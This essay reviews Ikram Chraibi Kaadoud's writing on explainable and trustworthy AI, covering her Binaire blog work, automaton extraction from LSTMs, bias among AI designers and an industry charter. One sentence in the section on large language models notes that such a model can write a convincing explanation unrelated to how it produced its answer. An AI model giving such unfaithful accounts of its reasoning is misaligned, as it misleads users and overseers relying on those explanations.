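# Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud's writing on explainable and trustworthy AI for the Binaire blog

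## The author, the blog and its readers

Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud is a French researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who trained in computer engineering and cognitive science. She works on explainable AI, the study of how to tell people why an AI system produced a given result. She has also written for and edited Binaire, a French-language blog about computing. The newspaper *Le Monde* hosts the blog, and the Société Informatique de France, the country's learned society for computing, counts it among its activities.

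### Training and posts

The International Panel on the Information Environment, an international body of researchers, has an undated biography titled *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud* on its site. According to the biography, she holds a PhD in AI and a double master's degree in computer engineering and cognitive science, and she uses explainable AI to model human cognition and the know-how of professionals.

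Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud's record on HAL, the French open archive for research, begins with a 2016 preprint on extracting implicit knowledge from electrical diagrams, which she presented at a conference in Arras in June 2017. Implicit knowledge is what people can use without being able to state it as rules. She pursued the same interest with LSTMs, neural networks that process sequences, in a poster at the Women in Machine Learning workshop in Vancouver in December 2019 and an article in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2021. Her record also includes *Neurosmart, une histoire de cerveau et de passionné·e·s de science* ("a story of the brain and of people with a passion for science"), a 19-page outreach report that Inria, the French national institute for digital science, issued in 2020 and that HAL files as a technical report.

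In March 2022, Chraibi Kaadoud was a postdoctoral researcher in explainable AI at IMT Atlantique, an engineering school in Brittany, where she belonged to the DECIDE team of the Lab-STICC laboratory. She introduced herself this way in her seminar slides, *Modeling Implicit Learning* (Chraibi Kaadoud, 2022), on a slide that also listed ethics and fairness alongside computational neuroscience and knowledge extraction. The IPIE biography places her at both Inria in Bordeaux and IMT Atlantique in Brest, and says she researches human-centred explainable AI, leads a European project on trustworthy AI, and teaches about ethics and bias. These wider duties suggest that the biography is later than the slides, but it may also be out of date, including where it describes her as an author and editor at Binaire. The firm date for her work on the blog is February 2022, when she signed the introduction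 to an interview there.

### How Binaire works

Binaire began in January 2014 at the urging of Serge Abiteboul, a database researcher at Inria. In his *CV*, Abiteboul describes himself as its founder and co-editor. He chaired the scientific council of the Société Informatique de France from 2013 to 2015, so the blog developed within the Society from the start.

In *Le mot du président*, de la Higuera (2014), then the Society's president, admitted that a blog might slow the momentum of *1024*, the bulletin the Society had only just launched, and make the Society's own voice harder to hear. He was reassured by how many computer scientists had been waiting for a chance to write about their subject. He described *1024* as a bulletin for people in computing, from students to engineers, and Binaire as a blog for interested, open-minded readers who need not be computer scientists. Authors unsure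 where a piece belonged could send it in, and the editors would decide where it fit best.

The Binaire blog appears on *Le Monde*'s site, including a 2021 post about two Paris researchers whose game-playing program had won 11 gold medals at a single Computer Olympiad. Research institutions have treated the blog as their own. In 2015 the Société informatique de France (2015), Inria and the CNRS, France's national research centre, jointly offered the public "two magazines and a blog", the blog being Binaire. The following year the Société informatique de France (2016) reported on Binaire's steady activity under the heading of science mediation, the French term for making research accessible to the public and discussing it with them. A presentation by the Société informatique de France (2024) ends its list of activities with "et toujours le blog binaire" ("and still the Binaire blog"). The Society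 also has an archive of the posts on its own site.

Researchers edit the blog, and they invite texts as well as receive them. In *Blog Binaire Le Monde*, an undated message to the forum of the Paris music research institute IRCAM, Abiteboul asked for proposals for a series on digital art, which Marie-Agnès Enard of Inria was to coordinate. A typical post opens with a few lines in which one or more editors introduce the author and the occasion, and sign their names. The author's text follows, with the author's signature at the end, so a name under the introduction does not show who wrote the article.

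The blog's posts from February 2022 illustrate its range. They include Binaire's *Alexandra Elbakyan* (2022), an English-language interview with the founder of Sci-Hub, a site that gives free access to paywalled research papers. Pascal Guitton, of the University of Bordeaux and Inria, co-wrote an explainer on the metaverse. Abiteboul introduced the computer scientist Wendy Mackay's lectures on how people interact with machines. He and Thierry Viéville, a researcher at Inria, introduced an essay by Jean-Paul Delahaye, who considers Bitcoin's reward scheme the worst bug in history.

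Viéville and Guitton signed the February 2022 introduction with Chraibi Kaadoud, and it is unclear from the signatures who drafted which sentence or who asked the questions. Viéville continued editing for years afterwards. He and Pierre Paradinas introduced *Isaac, la pomme et l'IA*, a comic tale, apparently from spring 2025, that bears directly on explainability. Stéphane Natkin, a professor emeritus at the Cnam in Paris, wrote it after a radio interview in which the head of the French weather service discussed replacing mathematical forecasting models with AI. In the tale, a young Isaac N. asks an AI system to study every online video of a falling apple. The system concludes, with a tiny probability of error, that an apple falls when someone lets go of it. Isaac can now predict the fall, so he has no need to ask why it happens and never discovers gravitation.

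### What she wants readers to be able to do

According to the IPIE biography, Chraibi Kaadoud aims through science mediation to open up science and technology to people of every background, so that they can "play an active role in their own digital environment". She also hopes for more inclusive and ethical computing. Playing an active role takes more than knowing what a neural network is. It includes being able to question a result, refuse a tool or ask for a different one.

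She shares this ambition with the institutions behind the blog. In their 2015 notice, the Société informatique de France and its partners called for a common scientific culture that would let people, including ordinary users, understand and master digital technologies. *Médiation scientifique* (2015), an article in the Society's bulletin, describes a method suited to this ambition. Mediators use questions and answers to check that the speaker and the audience still understand each other. Sometimes a member of the audience explains a topic first, and the researcher moderates the discussion that follows.

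A post from the same month as her interview gives some reason to doubt that access and activity are enough. Crystal Lee and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied how opponents of mask rules in the United States used data about COVID-19. They analysed half a million tweets and more than 41,000 charts, and followed anti-mask Facebook groups from March to September 2020. Lee told Binaire's readers that these opponents actively checked how officials had collected the figures and taught one another to analyse public health data. Some preferred raw tables to charts because tables seemed less doctored. They still concluded that the data did not justify masks. Lee argued that telling such groups they need more scientific literacy only confirms their belief that scientists look down on them. The post recommends that scientists show their doubts openly and help people evaluate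 arguments.

The finding matters for explainable AI because people also interpret explanations in light of whom they already trust. It does not refute Chraibi Kaadoud's aim, but it does mean that to play an active role, people need both explanations and some skill in judging them.

### Four terms and a refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system takes in a woman's income, debts, employment and address, and refuses her a loan. In *Vers l'XAI sémantique* (2024), Bollaert and Coppin, two researchers from the laboratory where Chraibi Kaadoud was a postdoc, present explainable AI as a response to the growing use of AI where the economic, social or safety stakes are high. The loan is a modest example of such a use, and it is enough to define the terms.

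*Explainability* is the capacity to tell a person why an AI system produced a result, in a form that person can use. If the applicant learned that her existing debts took up too much of her income, she could pay some off or show that the figure was wrong. A printout of the system's millions of internal numbers would be complete but wouldn't help her.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works from the model itself. If a bank used a scorecard that added points for income and subtracted them for debt, a loan officer could redo the sum by hand, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Authors disagree on how interpretability differs from explainability, and some treat the two words as synonyms.

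A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot readily understand how it gets from one to the other. A loan officer, for example, sees the application go in and the refusal come out. In July 2025, the French data protection authority, the CNIL (2025), published a three-part series on explainable AI. The series attributes the renewed difficulty of explaining AI systems to the success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

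*Bias* is a systematic skew in human judgement, data or a model's results. If a bank's loan officers distrust one district for years, their judgement is biased. Their refusals also bias the bank's data, which then includes few reliable borrowers from that district. A model trained on this data may produce biased results, rejecting solvent people from the district more often than equally solvent people from elsewhere.

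### An interview with an orthodontist

Chraibi Kaadoud, Viéville and Guitton introduced the post "Artificial intelligence in medicine: making the interpretability of neural networks a toolbox for the practitioner" (translated title). It is an interview with Masrour Makaremi, an orthodontist who was then finishing a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Bordeaux. Part of his thesis was about using the interpretability of neural networks to understand malformations of the skull and face. He says he came to AI through the lectures that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gave at the Collège de France in 2016.

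She contributed the post's framing. The introduction opens with the question of how much interpretability and explainability matter if practitioners are to trust AI. This is a difficult start for general readers, since neither term is defined until the fifth of the six questions. The choice of guest partly makes up for this. Makaremi speaks as someone who uses the tools at work, in line with the 2015 article on mediation, while the AI researchers moderate. His theme is also close to her research on expertise. He thinks the great challenge of AI in medicine is to connect the expert's cognition with the flow of computation.

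He illustrates this with a chess master, who looks at a board, mentally divides it into familiar groups of pieces, compares it with remembered games and sees a good move within seconds. If the same player gets the position as a list of codes on paper, such as "knight C4", he or she will probably need more time, may choose a weaker move, and may be too confused to answer at all, even though the information is identical. Makaremi argues that designers build AI tools for experts without knowing how those experts see a problem, and so risk presenting information in a form that the experts find hard to use.

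The chess example is the post's best explanation for non-specialists. It needs no mathematics, and a figure shows the position in both forms. It is weaker as evidence. Makaremi refers to published research on how chess masters store patterns in memory, but he extends it to dental X-rays only by analogy, and he reports no trial in which clinicians did better with a tool that matched their way of seeing. Mackay made a similar complaint to his in her lecture programme on Binaire that month, writing that much AI research concentrates on more powerful algorithms and less on how these affect the people who use them.

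The interviewers ask Makaremi why it is not enough for users to test a product, as they often do already. He answers that practitioners should take part continuously from the first stages of design, rather than in a monthly meeting, and that he has installed a small AI research team inside his clinic for this reason. They also raise the concern of Pierre Vladimir Ennezat, a hospital cardiologist who had written in *Le Monde* about the growing digitisation of relations between carers and patients. Makaremi welcomes this as a healthy challenge but remains optimistic, because he thinks people look hardest for human contact where there is the most technology. He supports this hope with quotations rather than data.

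His own definitions differ from the ones above. For him, interpretability means going into the circuits of a neural network to find knowledge that the practitioner did not have. Explainability "goes less far", because it only lets him validate the system's behaviour. In the loan example, a bank with his priorities would be more interested in learning something new about why borrowers default than in justifying the refusal. These definitions suit a researcher looking for discoveries, but rather poorly suit a refused applicant or a patient, who mostly wants to know whether the decision was sound.

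Makaremi's illustration is a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas that most influenced a network's result. His team made it by superimposing 1,500 side-view skull X-rays of patients whose lower jaw sits too far back. He believes it helps define how the jaw's position interacts with the structure of the whole skull. This leads him to the image in the title. He argues that turning the black box into a "white box" that people can trust is too small a goal, and that a neural network can become a "tool-box" for the practitioner's own thinking. Otherwise, he warns, AI may face another winter, with users abandoning it after its promises come to nothing. None of the six questions covers how a clinician would tell a real discovery on such a map from a mistake by the network.

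## Explaining what a neural network has learned

### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

For Makaremi, explainability "goes less far" than interpretability, but Chraibi Kaadoud ranks the two the other way round in research with Rougier and Alexandre. Their 2021 paper, *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, defines interpretability as the capacity to break down a black box's inner mechanisms, without necessarily understanding them. Explainability is the "ultimate step", where someone fully understands the black box and can pass that understanding on in terms people can follow. They add that an explanation depends on its purpose, the decision-maker and the situation. They write that taking a network apart may help an expert but does not always help a layperson.

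The interview with Makaremi came out on 28 February 2022, and a French orthodontics journal reprinted it in May as *Intelligence artificielle en médecine, faire de l'interprétabilité des réseaux de neurones* (2022). Both versions give only his ranking of the two fields. The introduction that Chraibi Kaadoud signed presents both fields as ways to "demystify" AI and does not compare them. Three weeks after the interview came out, in a seminar at the engineering school Télécom Paris, Chraibi Kaadoud used a definition of explainable AI that begins "Given an audience". By this definition, an explanation of a medical AI system could satisfy the engineer who maintains it but not the patient.

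In her slides, she also explains why neural networks are hard to understand. Each layer builds its own latent space, an abstract space with many dimensions in which the network represents what it has learned. People cannot read these representations directly, though machines can. She wants to know what a network has learned and the logic behind its behaviour.

### Rules that experts cannot state

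Her research starts from human memory. A teacher who ranks students by their marks can state the rule, because the knowledge is explicit. People can also learn implicitly. Those who type a series of symbols containing hidden repeated sequences get faster without noticing the repetition, and children learn to speak without studying grammar. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues argue that experts acquire much of their skill this way, through practice, and can put it into words only partly or not at all. Makaremi likewise told Binaire that much of what people learn from one another is non-verbal and spontaneous, which is one reason he wanted AI researchers to work alongside his clinic's nurses and assistants.

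A network that learns from experts' examples may acquire their skill, but the experts cannot state the knowledge behind it and engineers cannot read it in the network. Chraibi Kaadoud therefore wants to extract this knowledge. Extracted rules could help a company pass on know-how that would otherwise be lost when staff leave.

The psychologist Arthur Reber began studying implicit learning in the 1960s with artificial grammars, small sets of rules that generate strings of letters. He concluded that people learn such rules unconsciously. Nicolas (1996) disputes this, arguing that memory explains people's improvement at least as well, because they may just learn fragments of the strings. For example, someone who has often seen TX and XS will find TXS familiar without knowing any rule. The chess masters in Makaremi's interview also rely on remembered groups of pieces. If Nicolas is right, rules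 that researchers extract from a network may describe an expert's behaviour well without matching anything in the expert's mind.

### Following one sequence through the network

The 2021 paper uses Reber's grammar so the researchers can compare what they extract with the rules that generated the data. The grammar consists of six points connected by arrows, and each arrow adds a letter. Every sequence starts with B, follows a random route, and ends with E. The sequence BTXSE involves three random choices: T over P, X over S, and S over X. What can follow a letter depends on where it appears. In BTSXXVPSE, X follows the first S, but the sequence ends after the second. The network therefore has to keep track of how it reached each letter.

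The network learned from 200,000 sequences, all of them valid and about eight letters long on average. Its task was to predict the next letter. In BTXSE, for example, it had to predict T after B, X after T, S after X, and E after S.

The network was an LSTM with eight memory cells. At each letter, a cell updates its state as follows:

new state = input gate × new information + forget gate × old state

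The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. They control how much new information enters the cell and how much past information it keeps. An output gate then controls how much of its state the cell passes on. After each letter, the eight cells produce eight numbers.

After training, the researchers fed the network new valid sequences and recorded these eight numbers at every step. The sequence BTXSE produces four records, which they label B0, T1, X2 and S3 by letter and position. The final E produces no record because the network only has to predict it.

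The k-means algorithm then groups similar records together. The researchers choose the number of groups, *k*. Suppose the four records from BTXSE fall into groups 0, 3, 2 and 5.

The program draws a graph with one point for each group. It draws an arrow from a starting point to point 0 and labels it B0, then draws T1 from 0 to 3, X2 from 3 to 2, and S3 from 2 to 5. If the next sequence is BPVVE, its B leads to point 0 again, and P, V and V may add a new branch. When two records in a row belong to the same group, the program draws a loop. The result is a finite state automaton, a graph that shows which letters can follow which, depending on the route so far.

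A final algorithm merges points that allow exactly the same continuations. For example, the points just before the final E in BTXSE and BPVVE could merge, since only E can follow either. To test the graph, the researchers try to trace new valid sequences through it. The graph rejects any sequence that needs a missing arrow.

The paper's main technical step was choosing what to record. In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of network and failed to extract reliable automata from LSTMs. They suspected that some of the necessary information was in the gates. Chraibi Kaadoud and her co-authors reasoned that a cell's output already reflects the effect of its gates, so recording that one number per cell might be enough.

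### How much of the grammar the graph recovers

The network itself learned well, accepting over 99% of valid sequences and rejecting over 99% of invalid ones, both for Reber's grammar and for a harder "embedded" version. The embedded version puts a whole Reber sequence between two matching letters, so the network has to remember the first until the second is due. The invalid sequences were an easy test, however, because they were random strings and, in the embedded version, averaged seven letters while valid sequences averaged twelve. In a third, more convincing test, the network processed a million letters of a continuous stream without a prediction error.

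For the graphs, the researchers analysed 5,000 records at a time, repeated the extraction ten times and varied *k* from 6 to 500. They also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the groups are compact and well separated.

| Grammar | Number of groups (*k*) | Silhouette score | Valid sequences the graph accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reber | over 50 | over 0.80 | 70–100% |
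| Reber | over 100 | over 0.875 | 85–100% |
| Embedded Reber | over 50 | over 0.75 | 85–100% |
| Embedded Reber | over 100 | over 0.825 | 87–100% |

Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues summarise this as a fit of 80% in the worst case, although their own range for the Reber grammar starts at 70%. The silhouette score peaked near 400 groups, but the computation took days or even weeks at that number, compared with minutes for 50 groups. Using six groups, the number of points in the original grammar, did not produce a valid graph. The researchers therefore treat the number of groups, *k*, as a setting that users adjust to the level of detail they need. More groups give a more precise graph, but it generalises less and may be harder to read before the program simplifies it.

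The test has a serious gap because the researchers tried only valid sequences on the graphs. If the two Vs in BPVVE fell into one group, the program would draw a loop, and the graph would also accept BPVVVVE, which the grammar forbids. A graph with a single point and a loop for every letter would accept all valid sequences and score 100%, yet explain nothing. The researchers justify their choice by noting that the network learned only from valid examples. That is a good reason when the grammar is unknown, but they knew it and had already generated 130,000 invalid sequences to test the network. Their percentages show that the graphs cover much of the grammar, but not how many forbidden sequences the graphs would accept.

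### From letters to electrical diagrams

The method was meant to be applied to real expertise. Algo'Tech, a French company that makes software for drawing electrical diagrams, financed the thesis behind the paper. Its customers' diagrams can run to hundreds of pages, and the engineers who draw them follow habits as well as electrical rules. The researchers chose three diagrams with the help of experts and treated the 25 kinds of component along the wiring as letters in a sequence. Because some components are interchangeable, a program could generate 200,000 training sequences and 20,000 test sequences from the three diagrams.

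The network's accuracy was again over 99%. The extracted graph had 40 states, and the experts recognised in it much of what they knew about connecting components. The authors call this evaluation subjective and the results preliminary. They also suggest that one page could sum up a diagram of several hundred pages, but their graph covers only the first 93 steps of the test data.

According to Chraibi Kaadoud's seminar slides, the three diagrams were 30, 31 and 86 pages long. The team studied them by hand to write an electrical grammar, which Algo'Tech's experts then approved. If the team used this grammar to generate the training sequences, the experts were partly recognising rules they had already approved. A better test would be whether the graph showed the experts a rule they had never stated but accepted once they saw it, or helped a new engineer draw better diagrams.

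Chraibi Kaadoud has since taken the approach further. The slides show an automaton that a student extracted from sequences of Java code, but give no score for it. Her HAL record lists two 2022 conference papers, presented in Saint-Étienne and Valletta, on automata that represent complex systems through multivariate time series (several measurements taken together over time). This is a harder setting than Reber's grammar because temperature or pressure readings do not come as letters. Someone has to decide which readings count as the same state before a graph can show how the system moves between states.

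### LIME, SHAP and heat maps

Her automata are post-hoc explanations, since a separate method produces them after training. They suit sequences, whereas for a loan application or an X-ray, researchers more often use methods that estimate how much each part of the input affected the output.

LIME explains one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For the woman whose loan application failed, it might vary her income and debts and show that debt had the stronger effect on applications like hers. The formula describes the model's behaviour only for inputs close to the original.

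SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Suppose the bank's model gives a typical applicant a 50% chance of approval. This applicant's income alone would raise that to 60%, her debts alone would lower it to 20%, and the two together give 40%. Her debts lower the chance by 30 points if they are counted first and by 20 points if they are counted after her income, so SHAP assigns them the average, −25. Her income gets +15 by the same method. The two values add up to −10, which is exactly the change from 50% to 40%.

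Grad-CAM works on image networks, in which a late layer contains many maps of where the network has detected different patterns. It weights each map by how strongly a small change in that map would alter the result, then adds the maps into a heat map over the image. The skull map in the Binaire interview comes from a related technique, Score-CAM, which sets the weights by running the network on versions of the image with only certain regions visible.

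These methods can give different explanations for the same decision because they measure different things. LIME's explanation depends on which altered copies it makes, and SHAP's depends on the typical applicant it uses for comparison. An applicant who received both could reasonably ask which one to act on.

### Easy to follow, but is it true?

The main technical objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can be easy to follow and still misdescribe the model. In *Interprétabilité et explicabilité de phénomènes prédits par de l'apprentissage machine*, Denis and Varenne (2022) warn that an explanation can be more persuasive than informative. In *Explainable AI techniques*, a review for the CNIL, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) found that the main methods lack robustness and that scientists do not agree on what makes an explanation valid.

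People can test explanations, and Chraibi Kaadoud's paper goes some way towards doing so. Her graphs come from the network's internal activity, and anyone can check whether a sequence passes through them. A stricter test would be to give valid and invalid sequences to both the graph and the network and count how often the two agree. That would measure how faithfully the graph reflects the network, including its mistakes, whereas the published test measures how well the graph fits the grammar. Researchers can test a heat map by covering the highlighted area and checking whether the result changes.

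This partly answers the question that the interview with Makaremi left open. If covering part of the skull changes the network's result, the network uses that part. But it may do so for a bad reason, such as a mark left by one clinic's X-ray machine. Before calling the map a medical discovery, clinicians would need to find the same pattern in other patients and with other equipment, and preferably work out why it occurs.

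A faithful explanation may also be useless to the person who receives it. In their 2024 article, Bollaert and Coppin describe how early explainable AI ran into difficulty when it reached non-expert users. Researchers then turned to the social sciences to make explanations easier to understand, with some encouraging results but less progress than they had hoped. Bollaert and Coppin propose starting from what the explanation means to the user. Chraibi Kaadoud's definition also begins with an audience, but her 2021 experiment does not test the idea, because only electrical experts judged the graph. The paper ends with the hope of making machine learning accessible to "as many people as possible", but a graph with 40 states and long labels is unlikely to do that without someone to explain it.

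### What carries over to large language models

Like her LSTM, large language models begin by learning to predict what comes next from examples of real sequences, and nobody gives them a list of grammatical rules. Her account of implicit learning therefore fits them well, as does her argument that a network's knowledge is hidden from the people who built it.

Her extraction method is much harder to transfer to large language models. The LSTM used 7 letters and had 8 memory cells and 424 adjustable weights, and the researchers ran it on a laptop. A large language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of word pieces and billions of weights. It also has direct access to earlier text, so it has no small set of numbers equivalent to the LSTM's eight cells. A single readable graph of everything such a model has learned is not feasible. The method could still be useful for a narrow task with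 few possible steps, such as filling in a standard form, because the researchers designed it to focus on a chosen set of inputs.

Looking for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity has carried over better. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People still have to work out what each feature means and check that changing it alters the model's behaviour as expected.

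LIME and SHAP can also show which words in a prompt affected an answer. They need a lot of computation for long texts, and deleting words can produce sentences unlike anything the model normally receives, so the lack of robustness that Berkouk and colleagues describe is a problem here too. Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. These are often clear and suited to the audience, as Chraibi Kaadoud's definition requires, but a model can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer.

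## Bias, ethics and trust in AI systems

### The people who build the system

Even a faithful explanation shows only how a system reached its result, not whether it learned from fair data or whether its builders gave it a sensible task. The Binaire interview that Chraibi Kaadoud introduced is about a clinician's trust in his tools. She explains where bias comes from in two co-written research papers on AI designers.

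*Assessing the Impact of Cognitive Biases in AI Project Development* (Bernault, Juan, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) traces bias in AI to data, algorithms and human cognition. It argues that researchers have studied the first two but paid little attention to the skewed judgement of designers. An earlier pilot study, *Evaluation of the sensitivity of cognitive biases* (Cazes, Franiatte, Delmas and colleagues, 2021), likewise criticised the remedies for biased algorithms as mostly technical. It tested how aware designers were of three biases: conformity bias (going along with the group), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and illusory correlation (seeing a link where none exists). The designers believed that all three affected their decisions.

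The refused loan can show how such biases might affect a person. Suppose the bank has too few unpaid loans on record to train a model, so its team uses the loan officers' past decisions instead. The model then learns to predict whom an officer would have refused. The officers believe, without figures to support it, that people who often move house do not repay, so the model learns to mark down frequent movers.

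When the team tests the model, members who share the officers' belief see it reject frequent movers and take this as a sign that it works. A junior colleague has doubts but keeps quiet because everyone else agrees. The bank turns down the applicant, who has moved three times in two years for short contracts, although she has never missed a payment.

A technical remedy would be to delete people's past addresses from the data, but the model could still pick up the same pattern from how long they have held their jobs. The more basic mistake was to treat the officers' past decisions as a measure of risk. Someone on the team has to notice that, which is a good reason to study designers as well as data.

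The 2023 study covers three more biases, which the researchers call measurement, presentation and normality. Its main product is a mind map, a branching diagram of how cognitive biases can affect each stage of an AI project. The researchers tested it with AI professionals through interviews and a questionnaire that measures whether people accept a new tool. Most said the map had made them more aware of cognitive biases in their work, and some planned to use it when training new employees.

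These results show that professionals liked the map, but they don't show that using it led them to build fairer systems. People can know about a bias and still act on it, and the designers in the 2021 study already believed they were biased. A stronger test would give the same project to teams with and without the map, then compare how often their systems wrongly rejected people from different groups.

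Bernault and colleagues cite a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason that shows how confirmation bias works. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and proposed only sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. Trying a set they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3, would have shown them their mistake.

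Chraibi Kaadoud's 2021 test of her extracted graphs has the same weakness, because it used only valid sequences. A colleague with the mind map might have asked her to include some invalid sequences.

### A charter for companies

Chraibi Kaadoud has since taken these concerns into industry. Dihnamic, a hub supported by the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region of south-western France and the European Union, has helped manufacturers, service companies and public authorities adopt AI and other digital tools since 2022. In April 2025 it published the *Charte IA digne de confiance*, a charter for trustworthy AI. The archive record lists Chraibi Kaadoud, Frédéric Alexandre and Barbier as the charter's authors. Alexandre also co-wrote her 2021 paper.

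*Digne de confiance* means "worthy of trust", which is a higher standard than being trusted. People may trust a system because it writes fluently or because their manager bought it, but a trustworthy system gives them good reasons to rely on it. According to the charter, trust depends on the trade, the application and the level of risk, and technical methods alone cannot ensure it. A system could therefore be trustworthy for sorting spare parts but not for sorting job applicants.

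The charter has eight recommendations, each with a list of practical steps:

| Recommendation | Examples of what an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Human action and control | Decide where people check the system and how they take over if it fails |
| Robustness and safety | Set a tolerance for error and test the system throughout its life |
| Privacy and data governance | Obtain consent and trace data from collection to use |
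| Transparency | Record the system's design, performance and limits, and suit explanations to their audience |
| Social and environmental well-being | Reduce risks to users' thinking and mental health, and measure carbon use |
| Non-discrimination, fairness and diversity | Look for statistical bias in data and teach teams about cognitive bias |
| Responsibility | Name a "model owner" who answers for the system in use |
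| Dignity | Teach employees and consumers what the system can and cannot do, and seek their consent to automation |

Seven of these correspond to the requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, and dignity is the addition. The advice on fairness also returns to the subject of the 2023 paper by covering cognitive biases in teams as they conceive, design and test a system.

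Some of the charter's advice is hard to apply. Under robustness, organisations should make sure that "drift", a gradual change in a system's behaviour, is impossible, but no amount of testing can guarantee that. The looser advice on bias is to limit it as far as the organisation's business, its technology and the level of risk allow, and otherwise to document it and inform the people it affects. The charter sets no level of bias at which a company should stop using a system, so a bank could tell frequent movers that its model disadvantages them and continue to refuse them loans.

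### When expertise changes hands

The charter draws on discussions with more than 200 companies and partners. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues found that human and managerial problems were as serious as technical ones. Organisations had to train their staff, revise their processes and deal with internal resistance. The charter is also meant to close the gap between European regulation and what manufacturers can do and afford in practice. The charter has no figures for how many organisations had each problem, so it is hard to tell which were typical.

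The word "resistance" also needs care, because an operator who refuses to use a new system may be afraid of change or may have noticed that the system is wrong. A company that treats every objection as a change-management problem could overlook a fault in the system.

In *Vers une IA digne de confiance dans l'expertise humaine et organisationnelle*, Chraibi Kaadoud and Chardron (2025) draw on the hub's experience to consider how AI affects experts. Chrystelle Chardron works at Bordeaux INP, a group of engineering schools, and at Dihnamic. The two authors argue that AI changes people's roles as well as technical processes, and that it creates tension between automation and human judgement, and between complying with regulations and respecting how a trade works. Trust therefore has to be considered at the level of the system, the people and the organisation.

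Chraibi Kaadoud's writing for Binaire distinguishes data scientists, engineers who know the trade, operators and regulation specialists, and compares their attitudes to AI. If a system predicts when a machine will break down, for example, a data scientist may judge it by its accuracy, and an operator by whether the alarm leaves enough time to act. A regulation specialist may care most about the records it keeps. An explanation that satisfies one of them could be useless to the others, which fits her view that explanations depend on their audience.

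The authors recommend the charter, which agrees with the Binaire interview on the importance of early participation in design. Makaremi wanted practitioners to take part from the first stages, and the charter calls for the same for everyone a system might affect. However, the emphasis has changed. The introduction on Binaire starts from the role of interpretability and explainability in winning practitioners' trust, while explainability is only part of one of the charter's eight recommendations.

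Makaremi hoped that neural networks would become a toolbox for experts, but Chraibi Kaadoud and Chardron describe the rise of an "artificial expertise" that seems to be supplanting human expertise. This is a problem for their own recommendations, because people who no longer practise a skill will find it harder to check a machine that has taken it over.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that organisations have to comply with it in stages. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results, and must supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy,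 limits and known risks. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand those limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

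Putting a person in charge does not guarantee effective oversight. In *La résilience organisationnelle face à l'intelligence artificielle*, Vuarin and Steyer (2025) studied a fatal accident involving a self-driving car and the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which high-frequency trading helped fuel. In both cases, the "human in the loop" arrangements did not encourage people to stay vigilant in ways that complemented the machine's calculations. They recommend building doubt into the interface between people and machines. A loan officer's screen, for example, could show when an application is unlike any the model has learned from.

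### Does an explanation justify trust?

The best argument for linking explanation to trust is that an explanation can show why a model shouldn't be trusted. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a medical example in 2015. A model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because doctors had treated patients with asthma more intensively and more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered these patients.

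Testing the model's accuracy on the hospital's records would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in those records had received the same extra care. People found it because they could read the model's rules and knew enough medicine to see that one was dangerous. This case supports what Makaremi wanted for clinicians and what Chraibi Kaadoud wants for experts in industry. It supports post-hoc explanations less strongly, since the rules came from the model itself, and it provides little evidence about people without expert knowledge.

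Explanations can also make people's judgement worse. De Brito Duarte and Campos conclude in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that explainable AI may reduce some cognitive biases while worsening others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a review of 37 papers that also shows how explanations can encourage cognitive biases. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not the advice was right.

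Chraibi Kaadoud's research on designers needs to extend to users. A loan officer who already distrusts people who move often may see "three addresses in two years" in the explanation for a refused loan and feel that the system has confirmed his opinion. The explanation is accurate, but it strengthens the bias that caused the refusal.

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) argue in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* that the field of explainable AI works partly as a "shield". In their view, it absorbs criticism from regulators and the public, which makes AI easier to accept while the researchers who build the models continue their work. The article is the last in the CNIL's 2025 series.

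A study of more than 16,000 scientific publications found that the vocabulary of "explainability" spread rapidly from 2016, soon after the American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI, and gradually replaced "interpretability". Nearly 60% of the 100 most cited researchers in explainable AI had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field. Only 10 of the 100 most cited authors in AI appeared in the collection, and only one had helped write any of the 100 most cited papers on explainable AI.

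The field's share of literature reviews is also at least five times that of comparable topics in computer science. Berkouk and colleagues read this as a sign that the field is struggling to agree on its foundations. In their view, the reviews seem mainly to map the available methods for outsiders, such as companies, regulators and researchers from other fields. They stress that individual researchers do not intend to shield AI from criticism.

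The figures are good evidence of a divide between people who build AI models and people who explain them. They are weaker evidence for the shield, because they do not show that explanations led anyone to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. A young field that draws on medicine and psychology might have many newcomers and reviews anyway. The authors present the shield as a hypothesis that still needs confirmation.

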